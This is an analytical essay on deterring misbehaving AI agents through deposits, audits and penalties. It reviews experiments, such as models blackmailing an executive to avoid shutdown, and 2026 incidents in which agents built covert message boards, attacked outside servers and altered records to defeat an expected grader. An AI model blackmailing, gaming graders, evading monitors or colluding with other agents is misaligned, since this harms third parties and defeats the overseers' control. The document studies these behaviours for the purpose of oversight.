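The positive result requires honest participants to stay online and messages to arrive within a known time, perhaps days or weeks when the network is under attack. Under these conditions, Budish and colleagues give a system that punishes only the guilty, provided the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. Participants must also wait a long time to withdraw their money. If the attacker holds more than two thirds, then in Budish's rough analogy the attacker controls the system's courts, and only an outside authority such as the law can help.

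Similar conditions would apply to deposits from AI agents or the companies that run them. A deposit would do little to deter an agent that could finish its attack and move its assets before anyone noticed, or one that could influence the process for deciding guilt.

### How AI changes the price

AI lowers costs that used to protect weak systems, such as the cost of studying a victim or turning a flaw into a working attack. Suppose developing an attack costs $50,000 and each victim is worth $1. Only programs with more than 50,000 vulnerable users are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $500, 501 users are enough, and most little-used software loses its protection.

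*The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's 2025 summary of work by Princeton researchers, reports that about $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. If each attempt costs the same as before, each success costs about 29% less. The exercises are much simpler than attacks on real companies, so the percentage may not carry over. But the result is a problem for any safety test that measures a model only as its developer released it, since an attacker can cheaply improve the model afterwards.

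Anthropic published a more direct comparison of costs and earnings in December 2025. In a simulation, its researchers had AI agents examine 2,849 recently created smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents found two previously unknown flaws that would have let a thief take $3,694. Finding them with the cheaper of the two models tested cost $3,476, so an attacker would have profited by $218, or about 6%.

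That is very close to break-even, and the cost was falling quickly. Across four successive Anthropic models released over about six months, the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful attack fell by roughly 70%. If the price per word and the $3,694 gain stayed the same, the search would cost about $1,040 after another six months of such progress and about $310 after a year. The real profit could be smaller because other people would be looking for the same flaws, or larger because better models find more of them.

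*Failure got cheap*, a 2026 post on lucavauda's personal blog, estimates that the cost of attacks has fallen by three orders of magnitude and argues that attackers will therefore rely on many attempts instead of choosing their targets carefully. The estimate is probably much less reliable than a controlled measurement, but the reasoning fits Florêncio and Herley's account, in which attackers need to choose targets only when attempts are expensive.

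Defenders benefit from lower prices too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average, while companies often pay outside researchers thousands of dollars to report one serious flaw.

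In principle, a defender can afford a search whenever an attacker can. The search in Anthropic's study cost $1.22 per contract, and the average contract stood to lose $1.30. An owner who paid for the search before publishing the contract would have come out slightly ahead and left no flaw for a thief to find. In practice, many owners won't do this. If the software is already in use, someone also has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything and get every user to install it, and this work may not become cheaper as quickly as searching does. Cheaper searches therefore probably favour defenders of new, well-maintained software and attackers of old, neglected software.

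### How long a cost-based claim lasts

An attack that costs too much to be worthwhile now may become worthwhile if its cost falls. The safety margin here is the cost of the attack divided by its expected gain. If the cost halves at a steady rate and the gain stays the same, a margin of 2 lasts for one halving and a margin of 1,000 for about ten. The 70% fall in Anthropic's study corresponds to a halving every 3.4 months. The table compares that with a much slower decline.

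| Safety margin today | Lasts, if the cost halves every 3.4 months | Lasts, if the cost halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 11 months | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 23 months | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 34 months | 10 years |

The faster rate comes from one kind of software and one company's models, so it may not hold for other attacks. Prices also fall unevenly, because a new model can bring several halvings at once, and an overseer who overestimated the original cost has even less time. A claim with a margin of 10 should therefore probably be checked against every major new model, since annual reviews would be too slow. Wei similarly argues that assessments should state how much computing an attacker could afford and be updated continually.

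Some safeguards don't weaken when computing gets cheaper. A $1 billion deposit is still worth $1 billion, and a bank can still hold back 10% of a seller's revenue. AI could weaken these safeguards in other ways, such as by helping an attacker hide the evidence, but a new model doesn't automatically reduce the amount at stake. Where an overseer can choose, safeguards that put an attacker's money or access at risk should last longer than those that require computing work or skill to overcome.

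An AI agent that attacks from its own developer's computers doesn't pay for its attempts, just as it may not pay for concealment, so the expense doesn't deter it. The computing allowance set by its overseer limits how much it can attempt. With $100 at the prices in Anthropic's study, an agent could examine about 82 of the 2,849 contracts, giving it roughly a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two flaws. After a 70% fall in cost, the same $100 would cover about 275 contracts and raise the chance to 18%. To keep the risk at 6%, the overseer would have to cut the allowance to about $30, which would also leave the agent less to spend on honest work that had not become cheaper.

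## Experiments on language models

An agent that loses nothing by trying to misbehave might still refrain if it expects someone to check its work. Researchers have tested this by varying what language models read about audits and penalties, then counting how often the models misbehave. In most of these experiments, the model reads a sentence about an audit and acts once, and the run ends without anyone carrying out an audit. The results therefore measure how a model responds to a stated probability of detection, which is a much narrower question than whether real audits would deter it.

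### Stated audit probabilities

In an early experiment in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation and varied the stated risk of getting caught for insider trading. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) write in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that GPT-4 made an illegal trade under pressure from its manager and then hid its reasons when it reported back. Strong prohibitions in its instructions reduced the deception but did not eliminate it.

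The most direct test of whether penalties deter harmful AI behaviour is the 2026 paper *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*. It uses a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), in which models could send emails inside a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to the news summary *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*.

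The 2026 paper added an audit probability of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95% to the instructions of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also discussed the probability more in their visible reasoning.

These are large effects for one sentence, but a lot of blackmail remains. If Opus 4 and R1 started near their 2025 rates, they would still blackmail in 47% and 30% of runs even after a 49-point fall. One possible reason is that a model facing shutdown has little left to lose, which is Salib and Goldstein's objection to legal penalties. An audit may also come too late to stop the threat from working.

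The partial fall also doesn't seem to fit the simple inequality, which predicts that an agent with fixed payoffs will always blackmail below some audit rate and never above it. Either the payoffs effectively vary between runs, or the stated probability is one of several influences on the models' behaviour.

Describing who would be hurt did not consistently change how often the models blackmailed. Some versions of the scenario included a warning that the engineering team would lose their jobs or that the company would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but blackmailed at similar rates. Similarly, when the UK AI Security Institute replayed a July 2026 incident, telling a model that its target was a real person did not reduce its attacks.

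*From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a cruder version of the experiment on more models, 22 in all, with 100 runs in each condition. Some prompts included a sentence saying that a compliance team would review the model's actions, and others a sentence saying that no human would. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs with neither sentence, 71% when told about the review and about 95% when told there was none. DeepSeek V3.2's rate differed little, at 94% when told about the review and 98% when told there was none.

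It is unclear whether the review sentence worked as a threat. A model could also read it as a hint that the company cares about good conduct. A plain instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut GPT-4.1's rate to 9%, a much bigger reduction than the review achieved, so an overseer who has only one sentence to spend should probably spend it on the instruction. (With DeepSeek V3.2, the same instruction still left blackmail at 73%.)

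Mentioning oversight may even increase misconduct. In a scenario about leaking confidential documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked in 54% of runs when its instructions didn't mention review, 65% when it was told there would be a review, and 87% when it was told there would be none. At this sample size, the difference between 54% and 65% could easily be due to chance. But the 87% rate suggests that telling a model there will be no audits can itself encourage misconduct, so comparing this condition with one where audits are likely may exaggerate how much audits deter.

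Some of the measured reductions could also come from harmful behaviour shifting to forms that the scoring misses. *Prism*, a tool that automates research on AI evaluations, found that small changes to GPT-4.1's instructions led it to blackmail more indirectly, and that the scenario's built-in scoring missed this. If adding a sentence about audits to the instructions has the same effect, the recorded rate will fall more than the actual rate.

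### Telling a model that it is in a test

In another condition, *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* told the models that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed, R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved about as rarely as it did when the stated probability of an audit was high.

This makes sense if a test gives a model less reason to refrain from blackmail, because nobody is hurt, but also more reason, because someone is recording the result. The second consideration seems to dominate for Sonnet 4, and a stated audit may affect the model mainly by revealing that somebody is watching.

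The result for Opus 4 is more puzzling. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the model blackmailed far more often in the 2025 study when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. That comparison was between runs in which the model reached different conclusions by itself, and whatever made a situation seem real may also have made blackmail more likely. The 2026 comparison instead changed the label directly. Opus 4 might also have disbelieved the label.

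Newer models have made this scenario much less useful for studying deterrence. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in 0 or 1% of runs in every condition, including the one with no human review, which left almost nothing for a warning about audits to reduce. Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, so its good behaviour could reflect better values, recognition of the test, or both. A model that refuses to blackmail may still do other harm. Anthropic (2026) included all five models in the wider simulations that found sabotage and fraud among leading models.

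### When a small fine reduces compliance

Okamoto and colleagues tested fines directly, using an ordinary office task that a model is less likely to recognise as a test. Each of twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. A state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

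The company would keep that saving even if it was fined, as in Becker's version of the inequality. The smallest fine was $2,400, with an audit described as unlikely, so a violation was profitable unless the fine was certain. The largest was $7,200, with an audit described as likely, so a violation was unprofitable if the chance of a fine was above one third.

The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

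| Model | Rule required, no fine mentioned | Rule required, small fine | Rule optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

Seven of the twelve models complied less often when the instructions mentioned a small fine, and the other five still complied 100% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the Haifa day-care centres, where parents were late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The simpler of the two explanations for that study also works here. A model that reads only that the law requires certified suppliers may assume that violations have serious consequences, and the small fine shows that the consequences are mild.

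The models' calculations were not very consistent, though. Gemini 3 Flash mostly broke the rule when the expected fine was small, as the inequality predicts. But it complied even less when the fine was large and the instructions called the rule optional, although breaking it should then have cost the company more than it saved. Uncertified suppliers also offered better quality and delivered about five days sooner, so the gain from a violation was larger than the price difference. An overseer who set the fine based only on prices would have set it too low.

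This experiment has two limits as a test of deterrence. It raised the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so it can't show which matters more. And the company, not the model, would pay the fine, so the result depends on how a model weighs its employer's costs. It tells us little about whether a model can weigh a penalty imposed on itself.

In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, which is reassuring for auditors. The share of violations without such a mention ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models and was highest for two of the most compliant models.

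### From stated to experienced penalties

Auditing an agent differs from telling it that it will be audited, because an agent with a memory can check the claim against its experience. Suppose an overseer claims to audit half of all tasks but audits none. If the claim were true, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of getting away with seven violations in a row, so it would soon stop believing the claim. A false claim to audit 5% of tasks would last longer, because the agent would have to get away with 90 violations in a row to have equally strong evidence against it.

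A real audit can also miss the violation, and the overseer may fail to apply the penalty. To measure all of this, an experiment would have to randomly assign agents to different audit rates, let them keep their memories over many tasks, carry out the audits and penalties, and count every violation with a separate check. None of the experiments here does all of that, but some come closer than the blackmail studies.

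In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied penalties repeatedly in a simulated online marketplace. Four language models acted as merchants and wrote product listings over six rounds. A merchant could attract buyers by claiming features its product lacked. The marketplace couldn't check the features, but it could see complaints, and an unusually high number of complaints lowered the merchant's star rating and therefore its sales.

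The falling ratings alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour. The merchants became more honest only when each fall was followed by a short note reminding them to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have caused the loss. The lower ratings and the note together cut the share of invented features by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 to 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of the same length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect.

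Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were protecting their own sales. However, a version of the note that arrived every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. The experiment shows clearly that the penalty wasn't enough without the note, but less clearly that the note needed the penalty. Merchants that did not keep the note in memory went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

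The researchers also tried explaining to the merchants, in every round, that false claims would reduce their ratings and sales. The merchants then talked about correcting themselves in 27 to 69% of rounds, but about half of the features they added were still invented, compared with 6 to 31% with the note. So when models discuss an audit probability in their reasoning, as they did in the blackmail experiment, that is weak evidence that the audit will change what they do.

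Agents can also learn about penalties by watching others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time.

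When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 96% of agents cheated too. Adding one line, which said that an audit had reversed the decision and that the teammate had received a penalty, reduced this to 68%. Because the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects. The agents that read it were never audited themselves.

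The remaining 68% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably in part because agents could also learn from the record how to pass the faulty test. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. These results complicate the earlier idea that agents need to see others caught. Publicising a punishment may keep the perceived risk high, but if the violation is shown too, agents can learn how to commit it. An overseer could instead announce that it had caught and punished a cheat without displaying the code, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them spreading.

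A simple warning sometimes worked better than news of a penalty. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84 after an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in a group chat. But 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

### Training a solver with an auditor

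In all of these experiments the models' weights stay fixed, so the penalties can influence a model only through its input. Agarwal and colleagues instead built audits and penalties into training. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. One copy, the solver, receives a programming problem and either writes a program or declines. The other, the auditor, reads the program and either writes a test to expose a bug or writes nothing.

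Under the default rewards, the solver gets 1 for a correct program, loses 1 for a wrong one that the auditor catches, and gets 0.1 for either a wrong one that the auditor misses or declining. If the auditor catches nothing, the solver never does worse by guessing than by declining. If the auditor catches half of all wrong programs, a wrong program is worth −0.45 on average, and the solver should decline any problem that it has less than a 38% chance of solving. If the auditor catches all of them, the cut-off rises to 55%.

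The auditor gets 1 for catching a bug and loses 1 for a false alarm, but it is not penalised for staying silent about a wrong program. As the solver improves, there are fewer bugs to find and silence becomes the safer choice. When Agarwal and colleagues kept these rewards fixed, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time about halfway through training. This is roughly the problem from the inspection game.

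The proposed solution is a controller that keeps changing the rewards by choosing among eight reward tables, some of which penalise missed bugs more heavily or give larger rewards for declining. After each of 80 rounds of training, the controller tests the pair on separate problems and scores the results by what the overseer wants: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining and −1 for an uncaught error, with a deduction for false alarms. It then picks the next table, favouring those that have recently scored well but still trying the others.

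Agarwal and colleagues count any wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination. Hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals. The rate ended at 59.8% with the default rewards held fixed, 60.8% with simple right-or-wrong rewards, and 62.2% with a solver trained alone for the same number of steps. The reported 52% reduction is relative to 59.8%, the best of these baselines.

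No single reward table explains the improvement. At the end of training, the controller rated all eight tables almost equally and ranked the default third, even though the default failed when it was the only table used. Changing the rewards seems to have kept the auditor working.

Most of the reduction probably came from the solver learning when to decline. When the researchers prevented the trained solver from declining, it failed 58% of the problems, not much better than at the start, though the two measures aren't exactly comparable. It chose well which problems to decline, since it would have failed 86% of them. A solver trained alone with the same 0.1 reward for declining did much worse and declined 97.5% of the time, so the auditor and the changing rewards may have helped to keep the solver from declining almost everything.

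On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under right-or-wrong rewards. But it solved fewer tasks because it declined so many. By the overseer's scoring, it did worse there than the original model.

The study is therefore encouraging but limited evidence that repeated audits with real training consequences can change behaviour. Each method had only one main training run. The researchers could also check every program against reliable tests, which an overseer of harder work often can't do. The solver's errors were mostly bad guesses, so the result may not extend to a model that cheats deliberately and tries to hide it. Training penalties can backfire in other ways. Vaid cites evidence that penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

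### Punishment among people and models

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game, and running the same game with language models allows a direct comparison with people. In one version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses 0.6. A player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens better off than if they had contributed them all. Some groups also have a punishment stage, in which a player can spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The other players can therefore cancel the gain from contributing nothing by spending four tokens between them.

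In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and compared the results with published human data. Punishment raised people's average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

These results don't show that models ignore penalties. Without punishment, these models contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the final round, so there was less selfishness to correct. In three of the six sizes, models punished the players who contributed most, which gives players no reason to contribute more. Only the largest model clearly tended to punish low contributors. The models also changed their contributions little from round to round, so they may not have learned from punishment at all. More capable models could behave quite differently.

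In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in a similar experiment. But it relied almost entirely on rewards, with about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, whereas people used 166. Penalties do little if the agents most likely to break the rules can choose to avoid them. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed only 5.4 tokens and joined the group that allowed punishment just 28% of the time.

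In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), punishment sustained cooperation among simulated agents that split restaurant bills and could scold anyone who ordered an expensive meal. However, the researchers had assigned each agent a strategy, and one strategy was to behave selfishly until punished and then cooperate. An agent following that strategy cooperates after punishment whether or not it minds being punished.

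### The same incentives, different models

A model's training may matter as much as the incentives it faces. In the blackmail tests of *From 8B to Frontier*, when the instructions did not mention review, DeepSeek V4 Pro blackmailed in 99% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The scenario was the same, so the difference must come from the models. Training is the most likely cause, though some of the gap could reflect whether a model recognises the test.

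The other experiments show similar differences. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, without any threat of an audit. Compliance among the twelve purchasing assistants ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% under identical conditions, and Okamoto and colleagues could not predict a model's rate from its developer's description of its training. An overseer therefore has to measure each model's behaviour before deciding how much to audit it.

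Choosing a better model can also prevent more harmful behaviour than auditing a worse one. If audits halved DeepSeek V4 Pro's blackmail rate, it would still blackmail in about half of all runs, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed.

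## Incident reports from 2026

In most of the experiments, researchers told a model how likely an audit was and counted how often the model misbehaved. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI wrongly inferred from a published paper that a grader would check how they had done their work. They spent days attacking other computer systems to get around the check they expected.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and each other.

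### A check that nobody made

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents using the same internal service, and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and reached a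 limited amount of internal data.

The never-solved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. But if OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had a never-solved one, and most of those never used the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find the board.

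Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a flag is not enough and that a second AI model judges whether the agent used the specified flaw. They expected this judge to disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the grader left that step out and would have accepted the flags, so the attack did not improve any agent's score. In many cases, agents kept attacking for days after they had the right answer.

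Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the grader or access to it, but 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These aims overlap, because an agent could use a legitimate solution to make its cheating look honest.

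The agents also tried to change the records of what they had done. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some altered output, all of it apparently from small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, because the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. But both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, with little or no sign that they were trying to fool people. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which often described the cheating openly, so attempts to deceive one audit can leave plenty of evidence for another.

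OpenAI's oversight was slow. Agents first used a message board in May, during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using one, and the staff decided the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed some of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July.

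OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But the June alert also reached people in time, and they let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed how it responds to the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

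### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had handled the incident, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

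OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they mention. But it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report had more than 100, so readers can check only a small part of the evidence about motives. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that while drafting they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

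The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The counts of agents and messages probably depend little on the model's reading, but the accounts of why agents acted as they did depend on it much more.

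### A penalty with nothing left to take

Gans and Holden blame the incident on two of OpenAI's choices. The first was the size of the penalty. The agents expected nothing worse than disqualification, which would only take away their credit for the task. An agent with an impossible task got no credit for stopping either, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

Many agents also believed they had already lost. They thought the grader would search their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag, so any agent that had seen it on the message board was what they called "poisoned" and would fail whatever it did next. Coordinators on the board took advantage of this belief by asking poisoned agents to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, pointing out that these agents had no score left to lose and could help hundreds of others.

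The second choice was to settle on a grader in advance. If every agent faces the same grader, what one learns about it helps all the others. Gans and Holden would have the overseer choose the grader unpredictably, so that studying it beforehand is of little use. They think the third condition for deterrence, that evidence survives concealment, mostly held in this case, because the record of the main violation survived the known attempts to change it.

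This diagnosis fits what the agents expected, but a larger penalty may not have stopped them. The agents were taking a test, and a test score by itself gives a model nothing. They still went to great lengths to pass, which suggests that training had given them a strong tendency to pursue passing scores. Nobody has tested whether a score far below zero would have deterred them. A penalty also requires someone to notice the violation, and OpenAI did not notice the attack until it was over.

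In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This change combined several measures, so it is unclear which one mattered, but OpenAI does not describe any of them as a penalty.

### When expecting an audit makes an attack worthwhile

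The agents could have submitted their flags without losing anything, and the size of the penalty doesn't fully explain why so many chose to attack another company first. P. Jameson Graber addresses this in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*. A mean field game models a large population in which each member responds to the population's overall behaviour rather than to particular individuals.

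Graber's agent already has the flag but got it by cheating. Passing is worth 1, and the agent assigns probability π to the grader checking how it got the flag. If it submits now, its expected payoff is 1 − π. If it attacks instead, it may find a way to defeat the check and be certain to pass, but someone may stop it first, and then it gets nothing.

Suppose an attacking agent expects a 10% chance per hour of defeating the check and a 5% chance per hour of being stopped. If it is 40% sure that the check exists, submitting the flag now is worth 0.6. Another hour of attacking brings a 10% chance of gaining the remaining 0.4, an average gain of 0.04, and a 5% chance of losing the 0.6, an average loss of 0.03, so the attack is worthwhile. If the agent is only 20% sure, the average gain is 0.02 and the average loss is 0.04, so it should submit the flag.

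Agents may also attack partly to help each other. Graber's threshold includes this:

π** = η/(η + ψ + εaM).

Here η is the rate at which an attacker expects someone to stop it, and ψ is the rate at which it expects to defeat the check for itself. The last term covers the benefit to others. It is the product of ε, the weight the agent gives to that benefit, a, the speed at which attackers find a method that works for everyone, and M, the largest share of the population on the board at one time, which was 47% in the incident. If no agent's belief in the check exceeds π**, nobody attacks.

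The table gives the threshold for some illustrative values. In the second row, εa is 10% per hour.

| Expected chance per hour of being stopped | Expected chance per hour of defeating the check | Added value of helping others | Belief in the check above which an attack can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 33% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.7% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | None | 83% |
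| 5% | 0% | None | 100% |

In ordinary enforcement, people have more reason to be honest when they think an audit is more likely. The agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to pass, so a stronger belief in the check only made their flags less valuable and increased what they could gain by defeating the check. An agent that was sure there was no check would have submitted its flag, and the harm would have been one wrong test score. LaNeave also argues in a forum post that the agents escalated because they feared a punishment that did not exist.

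But fear of the check explains only part of what happened. In May, an agent in training had no internet access and tried to break through the same internal service to get files it needed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was trying to defeat an audit. Expecting a check probably explains why the agents in July continued after they had their flags, but they and their predecessors were already willing to cross boundaries.

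The model also explains why so few agents with solvable tasks appeared on the board. Suppose an agent is 90% sure there is a check. Reading the board gives it the flag, but it gets nothing if there is a check, so its expected reward is 0.1. That is better than the 0 it would get on an impossible task, but much worse than the 1 it would get by solving its task honestly. In practice the loss would be smaller, because an agent might fail a solvable but difficult task anyway.

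### Announce the check or protect the record?

Convincing agents that nobody will check how they got the flag would prevent the attack in Graber's model, but it would also defeat the purpose of the test. Graber prefers a record that agents cannot alter, even if they all work together. If attacking also carries some risk, then no agent attacks unless it is completely certain that someone will check.

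Protecting the record deters tampering only if the agents know they can't alter it. Some of OpenAI's agents correctly concluded that the logs they could edit were not the ones that counted, but a few edited them anyway in case it helped. Protecting the record also doesn't stop the original cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on 20 small coding tasks while a system they could not alter recorded all their actions. Some still cheated, and a third of those considered whether anyone would catch them.

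Gans and Holden want agents to be uncertain about who will evaluate them, whereas Graber argues that the agents acted on a mistaken belief about an unpublished rule, so the overseer should publish the rule instead of randomising. An overseer could do both by announcing what counts as cheating and choosing what to inspect only after the agents have finished. But if OpenAI had really checked how agents got their flags, announcing this would have confirmed the agents' fear. In Graber's model, that makes an attack more attractive unless the agents also can't reach the record, so an overseer should probably secure the record before publicising the audit.

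### What Graber's model cannot explain

Nobody measured how strongly the agents believed in the check or how they rated their chances of defeating it. The formula relates these quantities, but it can't give the actual threshold in July.

Graber compared the model with public data on 1,206 agents. For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to 92% in about 13 hours, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. The simplest version of the model, in which every agent has the same belief, roughly matches the total number of attackers and the time of the rise. It does not reproduce the long period at 22% or correctly predict which agents attacked.

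Graber gets a better match by letting beliefs differ and assuming that each discovery lowers the threshold for how sure an agent must be before it attacks. Suppose 22% of agents are more than 80% sure of the check, and another 70% are between 30% and 80% sure. With a threshold of 80%, only the first group attacks. If a discovery makes the check easier to defeat and lowers the threshold to 30%, the share that attacks rises to 92%. This explanation is reasonable, but the match is weak evidence for it because one can choose the unmeasured beliefs to fit the data.

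The model also takes the discoveries as given. Roughly a dozen agents made them, about a hundred reproduced them or packaged them for others, and about 700 used the results. Graber shows that a model of interchangeable agents can't predict when the few agents capable of discoveries will make one, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

Agents may also have influenced each other in ways the model leaves out. One coordinator sent about 10% of assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. To measure this influence, researchers would need to know which agents received instructions and when, but the public data do not include that.

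The model also has no term for agents that refuse on principle. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off joined quickly, but a few declined because they considered it unethical. If developers could make such refusals common, the threshold would matter much less.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A second incident occurred two weeks later, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models on simulated computer networks with their cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Unlike the first incident, it involved no imagined grader. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure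 the maintainer into accepting it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

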